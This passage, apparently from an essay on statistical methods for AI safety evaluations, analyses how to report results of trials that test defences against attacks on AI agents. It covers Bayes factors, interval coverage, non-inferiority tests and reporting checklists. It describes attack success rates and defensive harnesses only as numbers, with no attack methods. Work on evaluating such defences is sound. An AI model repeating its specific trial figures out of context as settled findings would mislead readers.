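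One secondary result looks more positive. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 51 of 64 with AI help succeeded at growing cells, compared with 40 of 64 without it. The one-sided p-value is 0.025, and the Bayes factor for improvement over no effect is 3.8. When the analysis includes everyone who was assigned to an arm, the success rates are 68.8% and 55.3%, the p-value is 0.059, and the factor falls to about 1.6. The paper concludes that AI access did improve performance on this task. I think that is too strong for a factor of 1.6, especially since it was one of several tasks. (People with AI help also finished it about six days sooner, which the counts of successes don't capture.)

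The researchers' preferred model, a Bayesian regression covering all five tasks, estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. That probability means the odds are about 6 to 1 that AI help raises the success rate rather than lowers it, but it doesn't compare a positive effect with no effect.

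### Intervals that are too narrow

Intervals can also be unreliable in small samples. The most common 95% interval for a success rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages approximately follow a bell curve when samples are large enough. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* tested how often such intervals contain the true rate (their coverage). It drew 100 true rates at random and simulated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sample sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. The 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with smaller samples.

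These results average over rates from 0% to 100%. The problem is more serious when attacks rarely succeed, because the interval shrinks to nothing if no attack succeeds. We can calculate the coverage exactly for 40 attacks:

| True attack success rate | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Coverage of the Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 95% |
| 1% | 33% | 94% |

At a true rate of 1%, two-thirds of such trials have no successes. The usual interval then runs from 0% to 0%, as if the system were certain to be safe. The Wilson interval, which Li and colleagues used, runs from 0% to 8.8%. It includes every candidate rate that is compatible with the data, judged by the standard error at that rate, so it can't shrink to a single point.

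*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for a single rate. With a flat prior, the posterior for the success rate after y successes in n attacks is Beta(1 + y, 1 + n − y), so the Bayesian interval takes one line of code. The paper found that bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data, were also too narrow. For comparing two systems, it recommends Bayesian intervals for the difference or the odds ratio. Intervals from Fisher's exact test are too wide. With 30 questions per system, 6.5% of its intervals for the odds ratio were infinitely wide.

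Bayesian intervals also depend on their priors. When the simulated models all had similar accuracy, the flat prior produced intervals that were too wide, though less so as the sample grew. In a mitigation trial, an interval that is too wide is usually safer than one that is too narrow.

Arawjo agrees about the CLT and the bootstrap but builds the software package evalstats on a frequentist framework, mostly for practical reasons. Many researchers and publication venues expect familiar tests, and Arawjo wants people to be able to improve their statistics without abandoning the methods they know. Arawjo also chose the package's methods based on simulations rather than philosophy. For paired yes-or-no results, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the Bayesian method from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, and it ran much faster. Arawjo reports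 that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items.

This is a good argument against one Bayesian method for calculating intervals, but not against Bayes factors, which Arawjo doesn't test. The package even uses a Bayesian interval for some ratings on a scale, because it performed well, and labels it a confidence interval for simplicity.

### Why not just estimate the effect?

Arawjo also prefers estimation to testing, and puts intervals and effect sizes ahead of p-values. This objection to testing applies equally to Bayes factors. A developer mainly wants to know how much safer the mitigation made the system, which a Bayes factor doesn't measure. A Bayes factor also depends on an assumed effect size, which readers may not notice. In the biology trial, a Bayes factor of 9.8 could have hidden the uncertainty that was obvious from the interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

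I find this objection convincing as an argument for always reporting an interval. In the invented trial, with 12 and 5 successes in 40 attacks, the 95% interval for the reduction is −0.6 to 34.5 points. A developer can see from this interval, but not from a single Bayes factor, that the mitigation may do almost nothing or may stop most attacks.

But an interval doesn't replace the test when "no effect" is a serious possibility. It gives the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, which may include zero, but it doesn't show whether the data made zero more or less plausible. An interval that includes zero may come from a large trial that supports no effect or from one too small to be informative. The interval's width helps distinguish these cases, but how narrow it has to be depends on the effect size one expected, which is the assumption that reporting an interval was meant to avoid.

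The possibility of no effect also lowers the estimated reduction. With flat priors, the average reduction in the invented trial is 16.7 points if the mitigation has some effect. Someone who gave no effect a prior probability of one half would give it 43% after the trial, so the expected reduction is 0.57 × 16.7, or about 9.5 points. A developer who multiplies 16.7 points by the expected number of attacks will overestimate the benefit of many useless filters.

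Intervals also can't make up for too little data. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a student compares eight prompts on 20 test items. The highest-scoring prompt is not the best one 43% of the time. Properly calibrated intervals for all 28 pairs of prompts avoid false claims, but they identify the worst prompt as worse than another in only 3% of such tests. With 80 items, they do so 97% of the time.

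### Claims that a change is small

Every filter risks blocking legitimate work, so a developer may want to show that a mitigation left the agent about as useful as before. A non-inferiority test does this. The team chooses the largest loss of usefulness it would accept, called the margin, and claims success only if the data rule out a larger loss.

Li and colleagues also gave their agents about 30 harmless tasks in each of the fifteen cells. On average, the agents completed 83.1% without a harness and 79.8% with one. Li and colleagues correctly note that the intervals overlap in every cell and describe the loss in each as within sampling noise, but this doesn't show that the loss is small. With Kimi-K2.5 on file systems, completion fell from 24 of 30 tasks to 21, and we calculate an approximate 95% upper bound on the loss of 28 percentage points. With flat priors, the Bayes factor in favour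 of no change is only 2.5.

The average over all cells is more informative. If we treat the roughly 450 runs in each condition as independent, the 95% upper bound on the loss is about 7.6 points, so the harnesses would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 points but fail one with a margin of 5. A single cell would need about 200 tasks in each condition, or fewer with pairing, to have an 80% chance of passing at 10 points if the true completion rate is 80% both with and without the harness.

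The design process used a 10-point margin with the burden of proof reversed, discarding a draft harness only when the results showed with confidence that it scored more than 10 points worse than no defence. A dozen tasks at that stage rarely gave that much confidence, so most drafts survived. This rule is sensible for a search, where a later stage will catch bad drafts, but it would be a poor rule for releasing a product, because almost any product would pass if the test were small enough.

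An equivalence test applies margins in both directions. The standard version runs two one-sided tests and finds equivalence if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margins. In the biology trial, that interval runs from −8.3 to 5.4 points, so the two arms count as equivalent with a margin of 10 points but not 5. At a baseline of about 6%, though, a 10-point margin would treat a rise to 16% as negligible. A badly chosen margin can mislead as easily as a badly chosen prior for a Bayes factor.

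The right report depends on the claim:

| Claim | Main result to report |
|---|---|
| The attack success rate fell by about this much | An interval for the difference or ratio |
| The mitigation costs no more than a stated amount of usefulness | A non-inferiority test |
| Two versions are equally safe for practical purposes | An equivalence test, or a Bayes factor with an interval null |
| The mitigation works, when it might do nothing | BF+0, with an interval |
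| The mitigation does nothing, despite a specific prediction | BF01 against that prediction, with an interval |

For most mitigation trials, I would put the interval first and BF+0 second. If the two seem to disagree, as they did in the biology trial, readers should check the prior before relying on the Bayes factor.

### What a reader needs to recompute the result

Readers will want to try other priors, so a report should include enough to let them:

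- **The counts.** Give the successes and trials in each arm, and define a trial. Percentages alone are not enough, as the Claude 2 disclosure showed.
- **All four cells, if the attacks were paired.** The totals don't determine the paired factor, as with CaMeL.
- **The groups.** Give the counts for each attack family, attacker and model, so that readers can allow for similarity among trials.
- **The hypotheses.** State the priors under both H0 and H1, the predicted direction, and the date on which the team fixed them.
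- **What the team left out.** List excluded trials, other mitigations it tested, and the rule for stopping.
- **The attacks.** Say how many tries each one had, and whether the team chose it because it had already beaten one of the systems.
- **The judge.** Give the model version and prompt, and its errors on human-labelled outputs from each arm. A single agreement score is not enough. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement, still led to false positives about 37% of the time.

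A report could give the counts in one sentence. For GLM-5 in finance, it would be: "Of 70 attacks, 5 succeeded both with and without the harness, 10 only without it, 2 only with it, and 53 in neither condition." Readers could then calculate both success rates, the interval from 1.3 to 21.0 points, the p-value of 0.039 and the Bayes factor of 4.8, or replace the flat prior with a better one.
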